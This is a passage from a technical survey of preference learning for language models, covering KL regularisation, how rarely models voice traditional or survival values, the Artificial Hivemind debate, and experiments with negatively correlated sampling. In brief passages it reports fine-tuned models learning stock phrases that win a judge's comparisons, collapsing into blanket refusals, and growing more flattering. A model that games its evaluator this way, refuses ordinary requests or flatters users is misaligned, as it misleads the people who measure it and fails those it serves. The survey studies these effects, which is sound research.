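Following up the work of Song and colleagues, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. They add a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself, whereas KL grows with its logarithm. This one-line change to DPO gives a better guarantee, which requires coverage of only the one policy the method is compared with, but the added penalty weighs much more heavily on rare stances. For a policy that takes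 some stance half the time, reducing the stance's share under the reference policy from 0.04 to 0.001 makes the KL divergence about three times as large and the χ² divergence about 45 times as large.

But caution is reasonable, because a learner that acted on two labels would often be wrong about the group too. Pessimism favours existing behaviour when the learner doesn't know what the group prefers, but it doesn't cause that ignorance.

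Theory doesn't always require pessimism. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) recounts a result that pessimism is one of many equally good rules when judged by worst-case performance alone. Pessimism's particular strength is that it can compete with any policy the data cover well. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that with a KL penalty a learner can use its best estimate without pessimism, and that the data need to cover only the reference policy. This works because exp(R/λ) limits how far the penalised target can depart from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, a stance with probability 0.001 under the reference policy can't rise above 0.0027. A weaker penalty allows larger changes, but the number of comparisons in their guarantee grows exponentially in 1/λ, and at λ = 0.1 one factor in it exceeds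 a billion.

### When generalisation is enough

The objection holds when a reply is new but its features are familiar from the group's pairs. If warmth, length and religious content varied independently in those pairs, a model can score a short, warm, religious reply that nobody has seen. The objection fails when a feature hardly varies in the pairs, or varies only together with another feature. A generator that rarely affirms faith causes the first problem, and can cause the second if its few religious replies all share other features.

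Many cases are less clear, because the generator may write religious content for some prompts and not others. It may seldom mention faith when a prompt says only that the user is grieving, but often do so when the prompt also mentions a church. A model could learn how much people value religious content from the prompts that mention a church and apply that to the ones that don't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give two reasons to doubt such an inference. First, the value of a feature can depend on the prompt. The ideal degree of conciseness, for example, differs between a summary and a story. Second, when people write their own prompts, those who see one kind of response differ from those who see another. People who mention their church probably want religious replies more often than other mourners do, so their choices may mislead a model about everyone else. Learning what a particular group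 prefers requires comparisons from that group between responses that differ in the relevant feature.

Large networks are also not linear in fixed features. For more general reward models, *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a coefficient due to Zhan and colleagues. For each reward function the learner allows, it divides the average error about the target's advantage over a baseline by the typical error on pairs like those in the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the learner allows a function that is right about every such pair but undervalues the faith-affirming reply, the coefficient is infinite. Ruling out that function makes the coefficient finite, but the justification has to come from something other than the recorded comparisons, such as pretraining, other people's choices or a belief that the reward is simple.

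A developer can test whether the generalisation worked, but not with held-out pairs from the same generator. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions, which here would mean writing pairs of condolences that match in warmth and length but differ in religious content. Having members of the group judge a few dozen such pairs would show whether the reward model predicts that they choose the religious reply 50% of the time when they actually choose it 95% of the time.

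## How similar the generated responses are

Zhang and colleagues tested how often language models write replies that express different values. They gave the same everyday prompts to 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between prepared replies, and to 21 models, which wrote their own.

### Two dimensions of values

The researchers compared people with models on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since the 1980s. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in other people, to self-expression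 values, which prioritise autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

Inglehart and Welzel found these dimensions by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales on which many survey answers vary together. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ten survey indicators behind them. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), people at the traditional end say that God is very important in their lives and that abortion is never justifiable. People at the survival end describe themselves as not very happy, are wary of trusting others and would not sign a petition.

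Zhang and colleagues used much more mundane prompts, such as requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast or help with talking to one's mother. Values can still enter the replies. For example, advice about a difficult conversation with a parent could stress respect for one's elders or the right to make one's own choices. In an exploratory study, about 200 people from each country wrote the replies they would have liked to receive for four prompts, and these two dimensions stood out among the four that the researchers had shortlisted. The researchers wanted a minimum test, since preference data ought to reveal differences at least this broad, even though two dimensions can't capture all human values.

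### What people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, with four short replies to each. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions supplied 42 of the 60 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all the replies. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for answers from different perspectives on a value dimension, then kept one from each pole and one balanced answer. The model can therefore write traditional replies on request.

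On the first dimension, participants scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational reply, 0.5 for the balanced reply and 0 for the traditional reply. Each participant's score was the average over their choices. The second dimension worked the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival.

In each of the five countries, scores peaked near "balanced", with a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants. The countries looked much alike, even though the same dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were not political. Since people disagreed mostly within countries, a developer who made one model per country would miss most of the disagreement.

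The main scores leave out choices of the default reply, which made up 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Many people were therefore happy with what the model normally writes, or at least liked it better than the alternatives. The default reply usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values. Including these choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

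### What the models wrote

Each of the 21 models, both open and commercial, answered the same prompts 20 times at a temperature of one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each answer with the balanced reply that participants had seen and decided which was, for example, more secular-rational. An answer scored 1 if it was more secular-rational, 0 if it was more traditional and 0.5 if the two tied. Averaging over prompts gave each model a score on each dimension for each of the 20 runs.

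In English, almost all of these scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that different models behave alike. They report that the models' scores align with only 41% of human preference scores, counting everyone who scored at or above the lowest model score on both axes. Someone can therefore count as a match despite being more secular-rational than every model, while someone just below the lowest model on one axis does not.

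The 41% depends partly on how few choices went into each person's score, so it isn't simply the share of people whom the models satisfy. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. After removing the default replies, a typical American had about three choices left per dimension. If people had no stable values and picked at random among the three remaining replies, a score based on three choices would be at or above the midpoint 63% of the time, and both scores would be 40% of the time. Random choice would produce almost the same figure as the study if the lowest model scores were at or a little below the midpoint.

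People may not have chosen at random, but the 41% figure can't rule it out. The averages are better evidence, because noise in individual scores tends to cancel out. People's scores centred on "balanced", so when they passed over the default, they chose traditional replies about as often as secular-rational ones. The models' own answers were nearly all on one side. Establishing that the same people consistently want traditional replies would require more choices from each person.

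### How often a set contains the rarer values

For preference data, it is more useful to know how often a set of candidate responses includes one that expresses a given value. Zhang and colleagues checked this for sets of four responses from the same model. According to their figure caption, an average of 15% of sets across models included a response expressing traditional values and 30% included one expressing survival values, so 85% and 70% lacked one. The main text instead says that such responses were missing in 60–80% of cases, which fits the mean for survival values but not the one for traditional values.

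The earlier calculations use a share of 0.04 for traditional replies. This comes from the 15% figure, because four independent draws at that share include at least one traditional reply 15% of the time. The same calculation gives a share of about 0.085 for survival replies. If the main text's range is right, the shares are between about 0.05 and 0.12.

These shares are correct only if a stance is equally likely on every prompt, which is surely false. At the other extreme, models might always give a traditional reply to 15% of the prompts and never to the rest. The average share would be 0.15, but no pair would contrast the two stances. If 15% of sets contain a traditional reply, at most about 8.3% of independently drawn pairs can be informative, no matter how the replies are spread over prompts. A constant share of 0.04 gives 7.7%, so the earlier counts of informative labels were close to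 the best case.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test at lower temperatures and found no steady relationship between temperature and the range of values expressed. A model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways, so the more random wording at higher temperatures need not express other values. Work cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that higher temperatures are only weakly related to people's ratings of a text's novelty and more strongly related to incoherence.

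### How far to trust the judge

On the prepared replies, whose labels people had checked by hand, GPT-4o was right 80–84% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 88–91% for survival against self-expression values, depending on the language. Errors of this size can't explain why traditional replies were so rare. If GPT-4o had mistaken one secular-rational answer in five for a traditional one, 59% of sets would have appeared to contain a traditional answer, many more than did. Even if it had missed 40% of traditional answers, their true share would be about 0.07 instead of 0.04, and about three-quarters of sets would still contain none.

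A bigger concern is that the judge counted nearly every answer as leaning one way or the other, even answers to prompts such as "Who were the Normans?" It declared a tie only when its verdicts for the two orders of the replies conflicted and it was equally confident in both. A plain factual answer may have counted as secular-rational just because the balanced reply mentioned tradition. The models also wrote at their usual length, while the balanced replies and all the replies the researchers used to test the judge were two or three sentences long. Some of the lean may therefore be neutrality rather than advocacy of secular values. Either way, the effect on the candidate set is the same for a group that wants a traditional reply.

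The lean also depends on language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. This is further evidence that models can express a wider range of values than they do in English.

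### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

In the better-known *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that models resemble one another in a more general sense. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two of them point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

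Their most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. Responses from 25 models appeared to form two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the interpretation of these results, partly because of the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of responses to the same request with that of responses to different requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request would easily exceed that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original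 study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still about two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the effect is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

The other main objection is to the example. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original responses. The river appeared in 90% of those responses and weaving in only 3%, while many other images each appeared rarely. In new responses from 15 models, the river appeared in 81%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Jiang and colleagues now describe the clusters as two regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot, and call the comparison with other requests a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

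Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an existing dataset of volunteers' answers to chatbot prompts. It compared those answers with responses from 23 open models to 390 prompts in 13 languages.

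| Pair of responses | Jiang and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues | Davey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.1–0.2 | 0.11 | – |
| Same prompt, different ideas | – | 0.70–0.72 | – |
| Same prompt, different people | – | – | 0.66 |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71–0.82 | – | 0.75 |
| Same prompt, same model | above 0.8 in 79% of cases | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The studies used different prompts, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons across columns. In the last column, responses from different models were more similar to one another than responses from different people, by 0.09. For responses from a single model, the gap was 0.20, but that compares one writer with several. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and they were about a quarter as long as the models' responses. When Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500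 characters and repeated the one-model comparison with a measure of shared character sequences, and again with a second embedding model, the gap hardly changed. Models therefore seem to vary less than people, though the difference is smaller than the original Hivemind comparison implied.

Newer models do not obviously give more varied responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average similarity between responses from the same model was still 0.805.

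### What the dispute means for the study of values

The objection to the Hivemind baseline doesn't apply to the study by Zhang and colleagues because they did not use embedding similarity. They compared each model's answer, on a particular value, with a fixed reply to the same prompt, and they had data on what people chose for that prompt. Their result would hold even if the Hivemind effect disappeared entirely. Its weak points are the judge and the small number of choices per person.

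The Hivemind results also give little support to the claim about values. Two condolences that differ only in a sentence about prayer would probably have very similar embeddings, although a religious mourner might care about nothing else. Two secular condolences could have very different embeddings because one is a poem. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that training made one model's answers to prompts from PRISM much more alike in their embeddings, yet a classifier still found more contradiction than agreement among them. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions were real differences in stance or incoherence. The most recent Claude model in the study by Zhang and colleagues was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A measurement of newer models would have to classify the values they express to tell us anything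 about differences between groups.

The pattern in the reanalysis, a single dominant response with a long tail, is worse for learning about minority tastes from preference data than two equal clusters would be. If 3% of responses compare time to weaving, only about 6% of pairs contrast that image with another, whereas half of pairs would contrast two equal clusters. The tail also means that the models can produce less common ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request raised the measured variety, although it did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

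### Where the variety goes

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open, but mention that developers may share sources of data or train their models on text that other models wrote. Later researchers have tried to find the stage of training at which variety disappears. The stage matters because developers often collect their first comparisons on responses from a model that has had instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, but not preference training. If its responses already lack variety, the first round of preference data will too.

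Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate stages of training. They measured how much responses varied in meaning on 15 tasks, as a share of the variation in responses from the base model, which has learned only to predict text.

| Version | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
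| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at once when it trained on reasoning written by two other models. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned Think model and recovered some variety when it trained on examples from a wider range of sources, but lost it again during DPO. RL-Zero skipped both instruction tuning and DPO and kept nearly all of its variety. On PRISM prompts, Think's variety fell by 78%. Its overall vocabulary did not narrow, so a reader who looked only at the wording could miss the change. Not all of the loss was harmful, because on tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety was wrong answers.

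These results suggest that the examples in instruction tuning can remove variety. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue instead that the examples mostly reveal preferences the base model already had. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on topics they would not test. The resulting model still favoured particular images for most topics. They then added one deliberately odd metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not adopt the sandwich metaphor and still called time a river in 48% of its responses. It needed five to seven copies of an odd metaphor to adopt it, but only one copy of a familiar metaphor.

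Fortier and colleagues also found the convergence in base models, which have had no fine-tuning. When they asked a base model to complete a plain sentence about time, it produced varied images. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87% of the Llama model's metaphors were about rivers. The evidence comes from metaphors on five topics, so it may not extend to values. But it fits the finding that models lean differently in Hindi, since changing the language, like changing the opening words, could bring out a different part of what a model learned in pretraining.

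Other research attributes more of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety but DPO reduced it. After DPO, for 40–79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, all the answers to the question had essentially the same meaning. These different findings may all be correct for the models studied, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the greatest loss of variety differs between model families. It also reports that some models' output is more varied than the human text it should match.

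Human taste may also make responses more similar. The same paper describes evidence of a typicality bias, in which annotators tend to favour responses that are more likely under a base model, even among equally correct responses. A reward model that predicts the annotators perfectly would still push the language model towards conventional answers, and collecting more of the same comparisons wouldn't change that.

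These explanations cover why the responses are so similar, but not why they express particular values. A model could converge just as strongly on traditional advice. None of the experiments on causes traced why English responses lean towards secular-rational and self-expression values, so the lean could come from the training text, the examples developers give the models or the preferences of the people who rate their answers.

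## Experiments that change only the responses shown

To test whether similar responses affect what a model learns from preference data, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets with the same prompts and the same rule for picking the preferred response, but different responses. For each training run, GPT-4o picked the response that best expressed one target value (traditional, secular-rational, survival or self-expression). This rule represented a group with a single, consistent taste.

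### The three pools

The prompts were the opening messages of conversations in PRISM. Because PRISM focuses on values and controversy, irrelevant topics are a less likely explanation for any failure to learn. People with opposing views also asked PRISM's models the same things. For example, Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of prompts from seven religious and seven non-religious participants asking whether God exists. They report that people's preferences still differed when their prompts matched.

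Zhang and colleagues set aside the participants' own ratings. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, and compared three pools of responses:

- One model, sampled independently. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four separate responses to each prompt at a temperature of one.
- 21 models, sampled independently. These were PRISM's original responses. The models date from 2023 and are not the 21 whose values Zhang and colleagues measured. Kirk and colleagues had told them to use no more than 50 words.
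- One model with negatively correlated (NC) sampling. The same Llama model wrote all four responses at once.

NC sampling generates a set of candidate responses in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this with a single instruction that asked for "four responses that represent diverse values" without naming any of the four target values. The model writes the four responses in sequence, so it can make each one differ from those before it.

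One of their examples is the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o answered it four times independently, every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. With NC sampling, one answer suggested the user might need human connection, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed starting with just five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. Choosing among these answers would let people express a preference about work and rest, though it doesn't correspond neatly to either of the survey's two dimensions.

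On the everyday prompts from the survey, NC sampling raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, averaged across models. For survival values, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

If each of the 60% of sets with a traditional response contains exactly one, traditional responses make up 15% of all responses, up from about 4%, and 30% of pairs contrast the two stances, compared with at most about 8% under independent sampling. If responses were drawn independently with a constant 15% chance of being traditional, 48% of sets would contain at least one. Most of the improvement would therefore come from writing traditional responses more often, and the rest from spreading them across more sets.

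### What the models learned

To label a set, GPT-4o compared every pair of responses in both orders. If it picked the same response both times, that response won. Otherwise the pair was a tie. The response with the best total became the preferred one, and a random choice settled any tie for first place.

Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways of learning from these labels:

- Prompt steering doesn't change the model's weights. It puts ten randomly chosen training prompts, each with its preferred response, into the model's instructions.
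- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.
- DPO starts from the SFT model and pairs each preferred response with the three others in its set.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, also starts from the SFT model. The model writes four new responses to a prompt, GPT-4o compares each with a random response from the pool, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

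The researchers applied each method to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4o judged that the adapted model expressed the target value more strongly than the original did. A win rate of 50% means no overall change.

The win rate, averaged over the three fine-tuning methods, the four values and both model sizes, was 53% with the one-model pool, 56% with the 21-model pool and 75% with NC sampling. DPO gives the cleanest comparison because its settings were the same for every pool.

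| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9 / 49.8 | 56.3 / 52.9 | 81.2 / 81.6 |
| Survival | 50.9 / 58.1 | 61.6 / 60.0 | 80.8 / 85.2 |
| Secular-rational | 52.8 / 51.0 | 52.7 / 51.9 | 70.1 / 64.0 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 / 59.0 | 63.2 / 61.5 | 95.8 / 87.1 |

(DPO win rates in per cent, for the 8-billion and then the 70-billion model.)

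Zhang and colleagues summarise the NC win rates for fine-tuning as around 70–90%. That holds for most of the 24 fine-tuned models, but five of the six trained on secular-rational values reached only 55–64%, and the larger GRPO model trained on self-expression reached 64%.

A win rate near 50% could mean that the adapted model won and lost equally often, or that GPT-4o could hardly tell it from the original. The standard errors suggest the second explanation, because they are so small that ties must count as half a win and be very common. For the larger model trained with DPO on traditional values, they imply that about 96% of comparisons were ties when the training responses came from the one-model pool. Training on these independent samples had left the model's expression of traditional values almost unchanged. With NC sampling, the model won about 64% of comparisons, tied 36% and lost almost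 none.

Prompt steering was less reliable. With NC sampling, its win rates were 77% and 86% for self-expression but only 53% and 59% for traditional values. For survival values, examples from the one-model pool made both models worse than the original, with win rates of 40% and 43%, possibly because even the most survival-oriented response in a set often still leaned towards self-expression. NC sampling didn't fix this for the smaller model, which scored 43%, the only one of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size in which NC sampling did not give the highest win rate.

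### GRPO was not a clean comparison

GRPO isn't restricted to the recorded responses, because GPT-4o also scores new ones during training. The responses in the pool still matter, since the model first learns to imitate some of them and its own responses are then compared with them. Scoring new responses isn't enough if the model keeps writing the same kind, because GRPO favours none of its four new responses to a prompt when they all get the same score.

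The pools are harder to compare here because Zhang and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With weak penalties, models trained for traditional or survival values on independent samples tended to collapse into refusals, and those trained on the 21-model pool ended up answering "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this with stronger penalties, so some of NC sampling's advantage in GRPO may come from its weaker penalty.

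However, NC sampling did better in all four cases where the one-model and NC pools had the same penalty. For traditional values, the win rate rose from 51% to 83% for the smaller model and from 62% to 79% for the larger one. The larger model's win rate also rose from 43% to 64% for self-expression values and from 49% to 55% for secular-rational values.

### Rare contrasts or faint ones

Training on independent samples failed more completely than one would expect from the number of informative pairs. Zhang and colleagues set aside some prompts for validation, leaving about 4,900 for DPO, or about 14,750 pairs. If 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, about 2,200 of those pairs would contrast a traditional response with another kind. That should be enough to learn something about a preference that GPT-4o applied consistently.

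The 15% may not apply to this experiment, because it comes from different prompts and from an earlier version of the judge that almost always took a side. The version that labelled the training data could declare a tie, and might have found fewer contrasts. The contrasts may also have been faint. Two independent responses might differ in a passing mention of family, but also in length, structure and many other details, while NC sampling prompts the model for responses that differ in values. NC sampling probably makes contrasts both more common and more obvious, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

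### Why 21 models helped so little

The 21-model pool did help somewhat with the two values that models seldom express. When the smaller model was trained with DPO, the pool raised its win rate from 49% to 56% for traditional values and from 51% to 62% for survival values. But NC sampling with one model helped far more.

Pooling responses from several models averages how often they give each kind of response. If every model gives a traditional response 4% of the time, 4% of the pooled responses will be traditional. Even if one model gave traditional responses half the time and the other 20 did so 2% of the time, the pool's share would be only 4.3%. Adding models helps only to the extent that their responses express different values.

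Models differ in style, and a learner may pick up on that instead. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM participants' choices. The model that wrote a response was one of the best predictors of how well the reward models did. The reward models favoured some models' writing and often failed on unseen pairs in which people had preferred a response from a less popular model. When the same model had written both responses, the reward models did substantially worse, even on pairs they had trained on.

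Those labels came from people, who may have had good reasons to prefer some models, whereas GPT-4o was told to consider only the target value. But Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models show signs of the same problem. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, the small model fine-tuned for secular-rational values on the 21-model pool began by saying that, as an AI language model, it had no personal opinions. This disclaimer was common in chatbot responses in 2023 and has little to do with secular values.

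The 21-model results also come from slightly different conditions. Both the original and the adapted model wrote under PRISM's instruction to be brief, which left less room to express any values. This may have pushed the win rates towards 50%.

### Why the favoured values also became easier to learn

NC sampling also helped with secular-rational responses, even though independent sampling already produces plenty of them. With independent sampling, the share of informative pairs is the same whether a stance appears in 4% of responses or 96%. A group that wants secular-rational responses gets them by default, but when most comparisons are between two such responses, we can't tell from its choices how much it values them. NC sampling adds traditional responses for the group to reject.

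The gains for secular-rational values were smaller, presumably because the original model had less room to improve on them. The standard errors imply that, even with NC sampling and DPO, GPT-4o judged more than half of the smaller model's comparisons to be ties.

That explanation doesn't fit self-expression, which models also favour by default, because the same model reached 96% on it. GPT-4o's definition of self-expression may explain the difference. It covers individual autonomy, diversity, environmental protection, gender equality and participation in decisions. A response on almost any subject can mention one of these, so a model could score well by adding them, whether or not they were useful to the person asking.

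### Using the same judge twice

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, so its mistakes could affect both steps. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 120 comparisons that they had labelled by hand, using one pair of responses from each pool for each of 40 prompts. It scored 85.8% on traditional against secular-rational values and 78.3% on survival against self-expression. GPT-4o earned half a point on a comparison if either it or the human labeller, but not both, called it a tie. A judge that always declared a tie would therefore score at least 50%, and 75% if half the pairs were true ties, which makes the accuracy figures less impressive than they look, particularly the second.

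The researchers deliberately used the same judge for both purposes. They wanted to know whether the choice of responses affects how well a model can learn a preference. That requires a consistent preference, but it doesn't matter whose. If GPT-4o interprets "traditional" oddly, it does so in all three pools and in the final test. So with independent samples, the model failed to learn GPT-4o's preference even from GPT-4o's own choices, which makes the negative result convincing.

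The success of NC sampling could partly reflect how GPT-4o judges responses. If GPT-4o treats certain phrases as signs of a value, and responses written to "represent diverse values" contain more of those phrases, a model could learn the phrases and win GPT-4o's comparisons without becoming more useful to people who hold the value. In the organic food example, the small models adapted for secular-rational values with NC data began "From a critical and nuanced perspective" after prompt steering and "From a scientific perspective" after SFT. Openings like these are an easy way to signal a value. Repeating the evaluation with a different judge, or with people who hold the value, could show how much of the gain depends on such signals.

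Recognising a value from a written definition is also easier than predicting what someone will like. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that strong language-model judges, including GPT-5.4, had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised responses, although trained human annotators also agreed only moderately with one another.

### From one value to a real minority

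In each run, every label favoured the same value, as if every annotator came from the target group (s = 1). This is the most that recruiting more people from a neglected group could achieve, and the models still learned little from independent samples.

But for the same reason, the gains with NC sampling are an upper estimate of what a real minority could expect. If a group supplies a tenth of the labels, other people's choices may push the model the other way. Real annotators also care about accuracy, warmth and length, and they may like what a model normally writes, as many participants in the survey did. Win rates on a value don't measure whether the responses remained helpful in other ways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because it covers only these two dimensions of values.

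Later studies with human labels address parts of this gap. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants two years later to talk to models trained on the original responses and ratings. The participants preferred a model trained with DPO on everyone's ratings to the untuned Llama model it started from. A version that also adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better.

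PRISM's responses therefore did differ in ways that a model could learn from people's ratings. The fine-tuned models became wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, all of which can vary between responses that express the same values. Individual ratings brought only a small benefit, as one would expect if the responses seldom differed on what divides people. But the small benefit could equally reflect the small number of ratings per person or a weakness in the method, and the study didn't vary the responses to find out.

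The experiment also gives reason for caution about replacing people with a model. When GPT-4o played the part of each participant, it roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own repeated judgments did.

Models trained on data from NC sampling still perform differently across groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a small model on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a set of human choices that Zhang and colleagues collected with NC sampling. They measured how strongly the model favoured the responses that people in each education group had preferred. In both datasets, the model tended to do worse for groups with fewer annotators. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on Community Alignment did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary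 education. People with the same level of education don't necessarily share a pattern of preference, and neither study shows how large the gap would have been with independent sampling.

Developers can also take responses from people instead of models. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses Reddit comments and selects sets that differ in popularity, sentiment and meaning, rejecting comments that are too similar. The responses then don't depend on how a language model tends to write, but comments that differ in sentiment don't necessarily differ in values.

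None of these studies showed the same people both independent and NC sets for the same prompts, trained a model on each set of choices, and then asked members of a minority which model they preferred. That comparison would test whether the gains Zhang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o carry over to people.

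## How the frequency of each response weights the result

Rare responses cause trouble because they leave too few informative labels. Enough data can fix that shortage, but if people disagree, the reward model's ranking can still depend on how often the generator writes each response. This is true even if a developer has unlimited comparisons that include every response.

### An average over opponents

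A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating the other responses, weighted by how often each of them appears. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this connection for RLHF, assuming that people compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues extend it to any distribution of responses μ.

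Take a single prompt, and let p(y ≻ z) be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z. Let the reward model give each response any score it likes. With unlimited comparisons between independent draws from μ, the loss is

L(r) = − Σ_y Σ_z μ(y) μ(z) p(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

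μ(y) · Σ_z μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y ≻ z)] = 0.

Since μ(y) is positive, it drops out, leaving

Σ_z μ(z) p(y ≻ z) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, its chance of beating a random response from the generator (drawing y itself counts as half a win). The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

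Because μ(y) drops out, a response gains no advantage from being common. However, other responses are compared with a common response more often, which helps the ones that usually beat it.

With only two responses, how often the generator produces each one does not affect the ranking, because the one most people prefer scores higher under any μ. The generator can affect the order only when there are three or more responses.

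### Three condolences

Suppose a mourner could receive a secular reply (A), a gently spiritual one (B) or a devotional one (C). Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want some comfort from faith and rank them B, C, A. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B always beats C.

| | All equally frequent | A and B 45% each, C 10% |
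|---|---|---|
| Borda score of A (secular) | 0.57 | 0.555 |
| Borda score of B (gently spiritual) | 0.63 | 0.505 |
| Borda score of C (devotional) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fitted chance that B beats A | 58% | 45% |
| True chance that B beats A | 40% | 40% |

B has the highest reward when all three responses are equally frequent, but A has the highest when devotional replies (C) are scarce. Devotional replies raise B's score more than A's because everyone prefers B to C, while A is preferred to C only 60% of the time. B's score minus A's is 0.5 × μ(C) − 0.1, so B scores higher than A only if C makes up more than 20% of responses, however the rest are divided between A and B.

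The 40% therefore get their favourite only if the generator often writes a reply that is nobody's favourite. Recruiting more people in the same proportions wouldn't help them, because the data are already unlimited.

The gaps in reward are small, about 0.3 in B's favour in the first case and 0.2 in A's favour in the second. But a weak KL penalty magnifies them. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, B becomes about 21 times as common as A in the first case, and A becomes about eight times as common as B in the second.

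Most people prefer A to B, but A is the last choice of 40%, whereas B is everyone's first or second choice. It isn't obvious which response should win. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics think this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

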